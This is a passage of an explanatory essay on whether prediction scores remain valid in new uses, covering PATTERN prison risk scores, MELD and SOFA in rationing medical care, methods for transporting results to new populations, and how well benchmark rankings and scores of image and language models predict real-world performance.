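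PATTERN was a poor fit because the policy was meant to protect people from a virus, and PATTERN doesn't measure how much danger a prisoner would avoid by leaving. If a 67-year-old man with lung disease scores just above the minimum category and a healthy 35-year-old in the same building scores within it, the score favours the younger man, although the older one is much more likely to die in an outbreak. The memo let officials consider age and health as well, but it made a score in the minimum category a condition of priority, so a small difference in predicted crime could outweigh a large difference in medical danger.

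There was a failure of prediction too, or at least a risk of one. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) says that an earlier review had found discrepancies in some of the measures used to create PATTERN. The reviewers worked with the Bureau to correct them in version 1.3, which was too late for the decisions made in spring 2020. The corrected version had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. (The AUC is the same measure as the c-statistic, so 0.5 would be chance.)

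Later reviews looked at prediction in more detail. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* added results for one, two and three years after release, and examined how far changes in people's scores were due to their age. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) is, according to the Justice Department's library, the first external validation. It wasn't entirely independent, because the National Institute of Justice also hired Labrecque and Hester for its own fourth review.

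This is more checking than most risk tools receive, but it tests whether PATTERN predicts crime after release, which is what Congress wanted it for. It can't show whether using the tool in 2020 sent the right people home. Counting how many of them reoffended would answer only part of that question. If very few did, officials chose safe people, but they may also have kept many others in prison who would have been just as safe at home. A researcher would also have to find out how many of the prisoners who missed out on priority because of their scores caught the virus, and how many died.

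## What happened when medical scores were used to ration care?

While federal officials were choosing prisoners to send home, American hospitals were planning who would get a ventilator if there weren't enough. Most of their plans relied on SOFA, a score that describes how badly a patient's organs are failing. The US transplant system had done something similar in 2002, when it began using MELD, a formula for predicting who would die after a particular liver procedure, to help choose who would get a transplant.

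Livers go to the patients with the highest scores, who are likely to die soonest without a transplant. The pandemic plans would have given ventilators to the patients with the lowest scores, who were the most likely to survive with treatment. Overestimating a patient's risk therefore improves their chance of getting a liver, but would have reduced their chance of getting a ventilator.

### How MELD moved from shunts to transplants

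A scarred liver obstructs the blood flowing through it, which raises the pressure in nearby veins. Doctors can relieve this with a shunt, a tube that gives the blood another way through. Some patients get worse afterwards, so researchers studied 231 shunt patients at four American medical centres to work out who was likely to die. Their formula, slightly rescaled, became the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease:

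MELD = 3.8 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.6 × ln(creatinine) + 6.4 × cause

Bilirubin builds up when the liver fails, creatinine builds up when the kidneys fail, and a high INR means blood clots slowly. The cause is coded as 0 if the disease comes from alcohol or blocked bile flow, and 1 otherwise.

In 1998, a federal rule required the transplant system to allocate organs by medical urgency and rely less on waiting time. Kamath, Wiesner and colleagues (2001), in *A Model to Predict Survival in Patients With End-Stage Liver Disease*, proposed MELD as the measure of urgency. They expected the score to carry over from shunt patients because survival after a shunt depends mainly on the underlying liver disease. They then tested it on four other groups of patients.

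| Group | Patients | Deaths within 3 months | c-statistic (95% interval) | Death rate at scores of 10–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, Mayo Clinic, 1994–99 | 282 | 59 | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | 27% |
| Outpatients, Palermo, 1981–84 | 491 | 34 | 0.80 (0.69–0.90) | 5.6% |
| Outpatients with primary biliary cirrhosis, Mayo Clinic, 1973–84 | 326 | 5 | 0.87 (0.71–1.00) | 13% |
| Patients with cirrhosis, Mayo Clinic, 1984–88 | 1,179 | 220 | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 26% |

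MELD ranked patients well in every group, though the result for biliary cirrhosis is based on only five deaths. The transplant system already used the Child-Turcotte-Pugh classification, which scored 0.84 on the hospital patients, and MELD wasn't clearly more accurate. But MELD relied on a few objective measurements, which matters when hospitals compete for the same organs.

Kamath and colleagues also asked whether each part of the formula still made sense in its new use. They suspected that shunt patients with alcoholic liver disease had done better because many stopped drinking and their livers recovered. Most transplant programmes already required about six months without alcohol before a patient could join the list, so candidates could expect little further recovery of that kind. Keeping the term for the cause of liver disease would have lowered their scores by 6.4 points for an advantage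 they probably no longer had. Removing it barely changed the c-statistics.

According to *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models*, Wiesner and colleagues later tested the version of MELD without the term for cause on the US waiting list and found that it accurately predicted deaths within 90 days. Germany also adopted MELD, and deaths on its waiting list fell from about 20% to 10%, although we can't tell from a comparison over time how much of the drop was due to the score.

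### Why women lost places in the queue

Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman's creatinine level can make her kidneys look healthier than they are. Suppose a man has a level of 1.5 and a woman with equally poor kidney function has a level of 1.2. The formula gives her 2.1 fewer points, which puts her behind him even if she is just as likely to die.

*Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women had 30% higher odds of death than men and a 10% higher risk of leaving the waiting list because they had become too sick for a transplant. Their transplant rate was 9% lower than men's before MELD and 14% lower afterwards. These figures suggest that MELD widened an existing disparity, although *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* says MELD created it. Part of the gap has nothing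 to do with prediction, because large donor livers often don't fit women's smaller abdomens, according to *New Developments and Challenges in Liver Transplantation*.

Kamath and colleagues asked in 2001 whether body size affected the score's validity. But their table of death rates separates patients by group and score, not by sex, so it couldn't show that the same score meant a higher risk for women.

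The United States added sodium to the formula in 2016 and switched to a third version, MELD 3.0, in July 2023. MELD 3.0 gives women 1.33 extra points, adds a blood protein called albumin, and stops counting increases in creatinine above 3.0. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports that its c-statistic was 0.869, compared with 0.862 for the sodium version. An average over all patients can barely change even when the order changes a great deal for some of them. MELD 3.0 would have moved 8.8% of the patients who died on the waiting list into a higher category, and most of them were women.

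It is less clear that the revision has saved women's lives. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* cites early research estimating at least 20 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year. But *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, which compared patients before and after the switch, found that 180-day survival had fallen for both sexes. Because men's survival fell too, something other than the extra points for women probably contributed, and the comparison can't show how women would have done under the old formula.

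### SOFA and the ventilator plans

A working group of European intensive care doctors developed SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, in 1994. It scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse function. Its designers wrote that it was meant "not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications" (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024, *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*). Other researchers later found that it predicted deaths reasonably well in patients with sepsis, and its use then spread. Sherak and colleagues cite a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies for the pandemic used SOFA.

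*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested three of the most widely copied rationing plans on records from 2014 and 2015, covering 111,885 intensive care stays by 95,549 Black and White patients at 118 American hospitals. A plan developed in Pennsylvania gave top priority to patients with scores below 6. In this group, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, Black patients' odds of death were 35% lower than White patients'. The score overstated Black patients' risk relative to White patients', so under this plan they could be denied a ventilator as a result.

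Creatinine was again part of the problem. Miller and colleagues note that Black patients have higher levels on average than White patients with equivalent kidney function. At the same kidney score, Black patients had lower odds of death. The test had understated women's need for a liver transplant, and it may have lowered Black patients' priority for ventilators by overstating how sick they were.

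To estimate the harm, the researchers raised the cutoff for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalize the adjusted odds of death between Black and White patients who qualified. In a severe shortage, when only the top group would get treatment, the change would have added 2,601 stays by Black patients, or 15.6% of the total, to that group.

That figure probably overstates the number of unfair exclusions. Those 2,601 stays had scores of 6 or 7, and the published totals imply that 9.4% ended in death, compared with 11.1% for White patients with the same scores. So there is bias near the cutoff, but it is modest. Much of the gap in the top group came from patients with scores of 0 to 3, who would have received a ventilator anyway. Some of the patients in the 2,601 stays may have been more likely to die than White patients who scored 5.

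*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* found a similar pattern in predicted and observed deaths. In its validation group, SOFA predicted that 13.6% of Black patients would die, and 12.0% did. It predicted 13.7% for White patients, and 14.5% died. The error was largest for Hispanic patients, of whom 13.2% were predicted to die and 8.9% did. Adding age to the score brought the predictions closer to the observed death rates for all three groups.

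None of Miller and colleagues' patients had COVID-19. Sherak and colleagues compared SOFA with age alone, both in COVID patients at five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and in earlier intensive care patients.

| Patients | Number | AUC, age alone | AUC, SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All admitted with COVID | 2,648 | 0.795 | 0.679 |
| COVID patients in intensive care | 642 | 0.698 | 0.562 |
| Intensive care patients, 2014–15 | 75,601 | 0.628 | 0.735 |

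SOFA was the better predictor for the kinds of patients it had already been used on, but clearly the worse one for COVID patients. One possible reason is that COVID often attacked the lungs first. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* describes a study of 675 patients about to go on ventilators, about 60% of whom died or went to a hospice. Most had 3 or 4 points for their lungs and 0 or 1 for each other organ system, so their scores differed little. Sherak and colleagues doubt this explanation because scores varied as much among their COVID patients as in the comparison group. They think part of the reason may be that age had an unusually strong link with death from COVID.

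Researchers found no significant difference between Black and White COVID patients' death rates at SOFA scores of 3 or more, though with only 673 Black patients they could have missed a modest difference. However, Black patients in an overlapping group from the same hospitals had 1.5 times the odds of scoring 6 or higher. If those scores were accurate, Black patients were arriving sicker, and a plan based on SOFA would have given more of them lower priority for care even though it predicted their risk correctly.

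The score also depended on who calculated it. Miller's and Sherak's teams took their non-COVID patients from the same database, but the median SOFA score was 4 in Miller's study and 8 in Sherak's. The teams selected patients differently, which may explain part of the gap, and Miller's team counted missing measurements as normal. A cutoff of 6 would have given top priority to about two-thirds of the patients in Miller's study and no more than a quarter in Sherak's.

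### Ranking patients with different illnesses

A c-statistic is the chance that a score correctly orders two patients, one who died and one who survived. If researchers calculate it separately for each illness, they compare only patients with the same illness. In a queue of 50 patients with one illness and 50 with another, 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain patients with different illnesses. Even if the c-statistic is high for both illnesses, it doesn't measure how well the score orders those 2,500 pairs.

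As with the health-cost algorithm, the same MELD score meant different things for different groups. Among patients with scores of 10 to 19, 27% of the Mayo Clinic's hospital patients died within three months, compared with 5.6% of the Palermo outpatients. MELD ranked patients well within each group, but a shared queue would put an outpatient with a score of 18 ahead of a hospital patient with a score of 12, who was probably in more danger. The two groups came from different countries and decades, so the contrast on a real waiting list may be smaller.

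The transplant system adjusts for some of these differences manually. Patients with liver cancer get extra "exception points" because the blood tests in MELD don't adequately reflect how serious their illness is. This is sensible, but somebody has to notice each mismatch and decide how many points to add.

In a pandemic, the queue for ventilators could include a 75-year-old whose lungs are failing from COVID and a 40-year-old with sepsis and several failing organs. Sherak and colleagues' results suggest that SOFA would underrate the older patient's risk, while age alone would underrate the younger one's. A hospital that knew the best score for each illness would still need a way to compare the two patients.

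Even a perfect forecast of death wouldn't show who would benefit most from treatment. MELD predicts death without a transplant, while SOFA was supposed to predict death despite treatment.

### Who could find and fix a mistake?

Kamath and colleagues presented their results to the transplant system's liver committee. After the formula was adopted, the national waiting list recorded who received a liver and who died waiting, so researchers could see how women fared. UNOS, which ran the system, could then change the formula for the whole country.

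Good records and a body with the power to act made the correction possible, but it still took 21 years. In the meantime, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, the sodium version of the score made the disparity worse.

The ventilator plans had no such arrangement. States and hospitals wrote their own plans, and the three that Miller and colleagues tested set the cutoff for top priority at 6, 8 and 9. Their study appeared in June 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, but it used patient records that were already several years old, so someone could have run much the same analysis before any hospital was short of ventilators.

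Hospitals don't appear to have used the plans in the first year. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in spring 2021 that no hospital had yet had to use them, although Miller and colleagues mention that Los Angeles County came close. This evidence doesn't cover the later waves. Because the plans apparently went unused in that first year, the studies of SOFA simulate the plans' effects on patients who in fact received care, so nobody can count the lives saved or lost because of the plans.

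### Was an unproven score better than nothing?

In spring 2020, hospitals that might run out of ventilators needed a way to decide who would get them, and they couldn't wait for a perfect score. The alternatives to an imperfect one were first come, first served, a lottery, or the judgement of exhausted doctors. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* notes that physicians usually overestimate how many patients will die. A written rule also makes it harder to favour a patient because of who they are.

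Miller and colleagues' figures partly support this argument. About 8.8% of all stays in their study ended in death, compared with 3.6% of stays with scores below 6. If a hospital gave 100 beds to low scorers, about 96 patients would survive, compared with 91 if it drew lots. Not all of those five extra survivors would be lives saved, because some low scorers might have recovered without intensive care. Also, about half of the patients in the Pennsylvania plan's lowest-priority group, those with scores of 12 or more, survived when treated.

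The argument is weaker for COVID patients. SOFA still did better than a lottery, but age did better than SOFA, and hospitals already knew every patient's age. Many people would object to rationing care by age, but that is a moral reason to prefer SOFA, so its defenders can't rest their case on accuracy alone. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* also found little evidence that models beat doctors once performance in actual practice is taken into account.

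An emergency can justify using a score before there is evidence to support it, but not leaving the score unchecked once patients start to arrive. By the summer of 2020, the Yale hospitals alone had data on more than 2,600 patients.

### Validation that never finishes

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model ever counts as validated, because patients, measurements and medical care keep changing. Their argument would apply even to a score with MELD's record. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model for predicting COVID deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 people died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but in a new location that number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189. A hospital that knew only the average couldn't have told whether the model would overestimate its deaths or miss nearly half of them.

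Van Calster and colleagues still want studies at many sites, and would find consistent results across dozens of them reassuring. But they also recommend a local study before a hospital starts using a model, followed by monitoring and updates.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, go further, objecting that researchers often choose outside test data because it is available, not because it resembles the patients a hospital will treat. They propose that every hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. The hospital would adjust the model if necessary and repeat the test at intervals. A hospital with no past records of a disease can begin with silent mode, as one team did with a COVID model.

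This suits a tool that warns nurses about patients on their own wards, but rationing scores raise three difficulties.

Small hospitals may never have enough data to validate a score. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome. At the 10.8% death rate among Sherak and colleagues' earlier intensive care patients, a hospital would need more than 900 patients to reach 100 deaths. It would need even more to check Black and White patients separately.

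Using a score to ration care makes the score harder to evaluate. As with any forecast that doctors act on, their decisions can change the outcomes it predicts. Kamath and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including patients from the 1980s, when transplants were less common, but a hospital that repeats the evaluation every year can't keep relying on patients from that period.

Finally, a transplant centre can test MELD on its own patients, but any change to the score has to apply to everyone on the shared waiting list. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* found that, in a German group of patients, one revised formula worked best for men and another for women. If each centre adopted whichever formula suited its own patients, a score of 25 in one city might mean the same risk as 28 in another, and a liver could go to the less sick patient.

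## When can performance in a new use be calculated from old results?

A hospital with too few patients to run its own study can sometimes calculate how well a tool will work there. Suppose it wants a program that flags draft discharge letters containing a harmful mistake. The developer tested the program on 1,000 letters, 200 of which contained such a mistake. The program flagged 90% of those 200 (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 90% of the other 800 (its *specificity*). It therefore flagged 180 letters with a harmful mistake and 80 without, so 180 of the 260 flagged letters, or 69%, contained one.

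On the hospital's wards, only 1% of draft letters contain such a mistake. Out of 1,000 drafts, the program would catch 9 of the 10 bad ones but also flag 99 of the 990 good ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged drafts, or 8%, would contain a mistake. The program still catches the same share of bad drafts and wrongly flags the same share of good ones, but a doctor who opens a flagged draft will usually find nothing wrong and may stop looking carefully.

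If p is the share of letters with a mistake, the calculation is:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as stable, though it notes that they can vary in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses a statistical model to show how much they might vary. A test developed on hospital patients already suspected of having a disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when used for screening in general practice. In the model, both could change by 30%. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research on real tests that partly fits this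 pattern. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity followed no clear pattern.

The hospital has a similar reason for doubt, because the developer may have planted obvious mistakes in its test letters. If sensitivity on the wards were 75% and specificity 95%, 13% of alarms would be right. Most alarms would still be false, but the program would miss a quarter of the mistakes instead of a tenth.

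### Reweighting the old cases

The same kind of arithmetic works whenever the mix of cases changes and the results within each group don't:

new average = sum over all groups of (group's share of new cases × group's average in the old test)

Suppose the developer of the drafting model found harmful mistakes in 2% of letters about short hospital stays and 10% of letters about long ones.

| | Mistakes in the old test | Share of old cases | Share of new cases |
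|---|---|---|---|
| Short stays | 2% | 80% | 40% |
| Long stays | 10% | 20% | 60% |

The old average was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. For the new mix it is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10%, or 6.8%. The hospital would get the same answer by counting each old short-stay letter as half a letter and each old long-stay letter as three.

With dozens of characteristics, there are too many groups to list. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) instead weights each old case by the estimated odds that a case with its characteristics comes from the new setting. This requires the characteristics of the new cases but not their outcomes. The method also works for a badly built prediction model, because it estimates the model's errors without assuming the model is right.

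Steingrimsson and colleagues call a characteristic a *prediction error modifier* if the size of a model's errors varies with it. Length of stay is one here. A new mix of cases changes average performance, for better or worse, only if it changes the share of cases with such characteristics.

The calculation may still be possible when a hospital can't share patient records. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) presents a method that uses only summary figures from the new population, under much the same conditions.

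One condition is that cases with the same characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both settings, not just the same average. Suppose a model predicts that a certain kind of patient will stay for five days. At one hospital, all of these patients do. At another, half stay for one day and half for nine. The average is five days at both hospitals, but the prediction is exactly right for each of these patients at the first and four days off for each of them at the second.

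This condition can fail over time, as it did for EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts the risk of death from heart surgery. Patients in 2011 had more risk factors than those in 2001, so reweighting its 2001 results to match them would have forecast a higher death rate, but the rate fell.

The other condition is that every type of case in the new use also occurred in the old data. If the developer tested no letters about children, no weighting can produce a result for them. Having very few letters of one type is nearly as bad. If the old test had included only ten long-stay letters and one had a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for that group's mistake rate would run from under 1% to about 45%. Giving those ten letters 60% of the weight would make the overall estimate almost useless.

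The hospital can check for missing types of case by comparing its records with the developer's. It can't check the relation within groups without outcomes from its own patients, which it had hoped to avoid collecting. A small sample from one large group would at least expose a gross failure.

### Why the reason for a difference matters

Even when the hospital knows exactly how its mix of cases differs, it may need to know why it differs. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) presents a theory of *transportability*, or when researchers can use an experiment in one population to work out a treatment's effect in another.

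They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among younger people and 30 points among older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 16 points. If 60% of New Yorkers are older and the effect at each age is the same, the average effect in New York is 22 points. This is reweighting again:

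effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles at that age × share of New Yorkers of that age)

Now suppose nobody recorded age, only scores on a language test. Language skill doesn't affect recovery, but in Los Angeles the high scorers are exactly the older people, so the measured effect is 10 points among low scorers and 30 among high scorers. In New York, 60% of people score high. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the effect there is 22 points, as before. If instead the two cities have the same mix of ages and many New Yorkers learn the language younger, the effect is still 16 points, and reweighting by language score wrongly gives 22. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of the same data wouldn't show which answer is right.

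Pearl and Bareinboim therefore start from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. They add a square pointing to anything whose causes might differ between the two populations. In the age example, a square points to age but not to recovery, because the researcher assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. In the language example, the researcher has to decide whether the square should point to age or to language skill, and the two choices lead to different formulas.

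Some diagrams show that a difference doesn't matter. If New Yorkers differ only in being more willing to seek the treatment, the trial's result needs no adjustment, because the trial assigned treatment at random. But the trial doesn't help if New York's hospitals gave better aftercare that nobody had measured. The diagram would then have a square pointing directly to recovery, and researchers would have to estimate the effect from New York's own records. Those records wouldn't be enough either if hidden factors influenced both who got treated and who recovered. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding, for any such diagram, whether the effect can be calculated from the trial and the records.

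The hospital's calculation of 6.8% has the same weakness as the one in the language example. Long stays may have had more mistakes in the old test because those patients had complicated illnesses. If the new hospital has more long stays because its patients are sicker, 6.8% is a reasonable forecast. If its patients are no sicker but wait longer for places in care homes, the actual rate could be close to the original 3.6%.

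One objection is that researchers rarely know enough to draw the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method needs this knowledge, but argue that the assumptions are there whether or not anyone writes them down. They complain that researchers would rather list threats to a result, which looks prudent, than state what would have to be true for it to carry over, which invites criticism. I think they are right about this. Some of the knowledge can also come from people who don't know the mathematics, such as a hospital manager answering a question about care-home places.

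### What repeated measurements can show

*Generalizability theory* deals instead with uncertainty about how much a score would change with other test items, other raters or another day. Researchers first run a *G-study* to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They then use the results in a *D-study* to work out how precise the scores from a particular test design would be.

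Suppose doctors grade a model's letters out of 100. The variance between letters is 400, between graders 25 and between days 4. If these sources act independently, the variance of an average score is:

400 / number of letters + 25 / number of graders + 4 / number of days

With 100 letters, one grader and one day, the variance is 33, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points. Doubling the number of letters reduces the standard error only to 5.6, while using four graders reduces it to 3.8. The hospital can work this out before paying anyone to grade more letters.

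The right standard error also depends on what the hospital wants to conclude. If it cares only about the scores this one grader would give, differences between graders don't matter and the standard error is 2.8. Reynolds mentions a textbook example in which two investigators generalise differently from the same variance estimates.

But the theory covers only the sources of variation that the study sampled. If all 100 letters came from the heart ward, the G-study can't estimate how much scores vary between wards. The standard error would be 3.8 points even if the model failed on most psychiatric patients. Grading more heart letters would make the figure look more precise but wouldn't show how well the model does in psychiatry. Reynolds suggests a wider study that samples both the old and new conditions, which is sound but requires collecting new data.

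### Do rankings survive better than scores?

A hospital choosing between models might not need their exact scores if it could trust their ranking. The best-known evidence on whether rankings hold on new data comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set of 10,000 photographs, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The researchers took images from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels using the original instructions.

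Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The researchers doubted that years of competition had tuned the models to the old photographs, because newer models had had more opportunity for such tuning but lost less accuracy. They thought the new images were slightly harder.

The order of the models hardly changed. The new scores also followed a simple line:

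new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For the model ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old test, the formula gives 66.7% on the new one. Its actual score was 67.0%. So once researchers have run some models on new data, they may be able to predict how others will score on it. They still need the new data to find the line, which can be quite different for other datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, its slope was 1.69.

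This was a mild test of whether rankings carry over, because both sets contained the same kinds of objects from the same source. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a set that differed much more from ImageNet, with 1,000 unrelated categories and images a program chose by their captions. They retrained nine model designs on it from scratch. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the ranking was identical. This is good evidence that the better designs were better in general, but weaker evidence about a finished model that a buyer will use without retraining.

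Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet by searching captions and found that models trained on the original did much worse on the new version. They think this happened because the people who selected images for the original looked at the pictures and tended to keep stereotypical examples. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews such work and reports the same pattern, in which accuracy drops sharply but the models' rankings stay stable.

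The link between ImageNet accuracy and performance on other datasets is weaker for practical tasks. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested models on six image datasets collected to solve real problems, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On several of these datasets, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

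Rankings of language models are even less stable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ran 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement wasn't much higher between benchmarks on the same subject, with an average of 0.55 for the two on mathematics.

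The researchers suspected that some models had seen more material resembling particular tests during training, so they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement on two mathematics benchmarks without using the benchmarks' training data. These results are somewhat encouraging for a hospital that plans to train a model on its own letters. A hospital that will use a model as sold should expect the lower figure, although Zhang and colleagues tested only fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

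Some specialised benchmarks have done better. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes to a company. Its ranking of 12 models closely matched their ranking on real changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and it ranked the better forecaster higher in 89% of pairs. But the correlation's 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92, and the correlation fell to 0.73 when two changes at US banks were excluded. *SHELF* (2026) uses artificial library records to test models that sort texts by subject. Its ranking of models largely held on two real collections, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 in an early comparison.

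Models' ranking can also change when the benchmark stays the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reran ten models on cybersecurity benchmarks after standardising settings such as the prompt format. Nine of the models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. A hospital that writes its own prompt has changed one of those settings, so it can't assume that the published ranking still applies.

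An old ranking is generally better evidence than an old score, and is most useful for deciding which models to test first. It can't show whether the top-ranked model is good enough for the new use. If the hospital can tolerate harmful mistakes in 3% of letters, it needs to know how often that model makes them.

### A new outcome or a new decision

All these methods can estimate only the outcome that was recorded in the old study. Reweighting the newspaper test's results towards longer, messier texts would give a better estimate of how often summaries of such texts are faithful. It couldn't estimate how often family doctors give patients the right medicines, because nobody recorded that in the old cases. Reweighting the health-cost algorithm's results to a new city would better predict its errors about cost there, but it wouldn't help the hospital tell who is ill.

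Sometimes the outcome needed for the new use is missing only for certain people. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an employer mostly has performance records for people it hired. If it starts considering the kind of applicant it used to reject, the old data contain no outcomes for such applicants that could be reweighted, and collecting more records on current staff wouldn't help.

The value of a new decision also depends on what happens when people act on the score. Suppose the hospital wants to send routine letters without a doctor's check. If another hospital has tested this in a randomised trial, transportability theory may show how to adjust the result for different patients. But if nobody has tried it, there is no measured effect to adjust, and scoring more letters will not provide one.

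## Do a language model's test scores predict how it performs in real work?

Methods for reusing old results can't forecast an outcome that nobody has recorded, so somebody has to measure both test scores and success at real work to learn whether one predicts the other. Developers of language model tests seldom do this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 31.2% of the articles compared results with a more realistic setting, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The studies that do measure both are mostly discouraging, though each covers only a few models and one kind of work.

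### Where patients lost the diagnosis

The most informative study comes from medicine and was led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of benchmarks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as one about a persistent headache, and asked them to imagine they were the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

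The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often as those using one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

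The transcripts show where the loss occurred.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models' success rate fell from about 95% when they worked alone to 69% when a person described the symptoms. The success rate for participants' final answers was lower still, at less than 35%. Command R+ ranked last when the models worked alone and first in conversation, although the differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

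Part of the first loss came from participants leaving out information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's opening message gave only some of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

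The second loss is more surprising because the right answer was often already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. They tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, covering the same conditions as the users' scenarios. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

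The researchers also tried replacing human participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra percentage point among simulated patients went with one extra point among real people. The slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the right action, a weak relation at best.

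Nobody in the study was ill, and people with a frightening headache may describe it more or less carefully than the participants did. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether the people using them would do better too. A model that asked good questions could draw out some of the facts users leave out, and one that explained which of its suggestions mattered most could help users choose among them. MedQA tests neither skill, because each question already contains the facts and the model only has to pick an answer.

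In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) propose checking medical benchmarks against hospital records. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on benchmarks made from exams. They suggest matching exam questions with the records of similar patients, then measuring whether a model's accuracy on the questions predicts its accuracy on the patients. Their first experiments found significant gaps in popular benchmarks. This check would suit the hospital that wants discharge letters, since its model will read notes that clinicians wrote. It would probably have missed the failure in Bean and colleagues' study, because a medical record contains information that a clinician has already drawn out of the patient.

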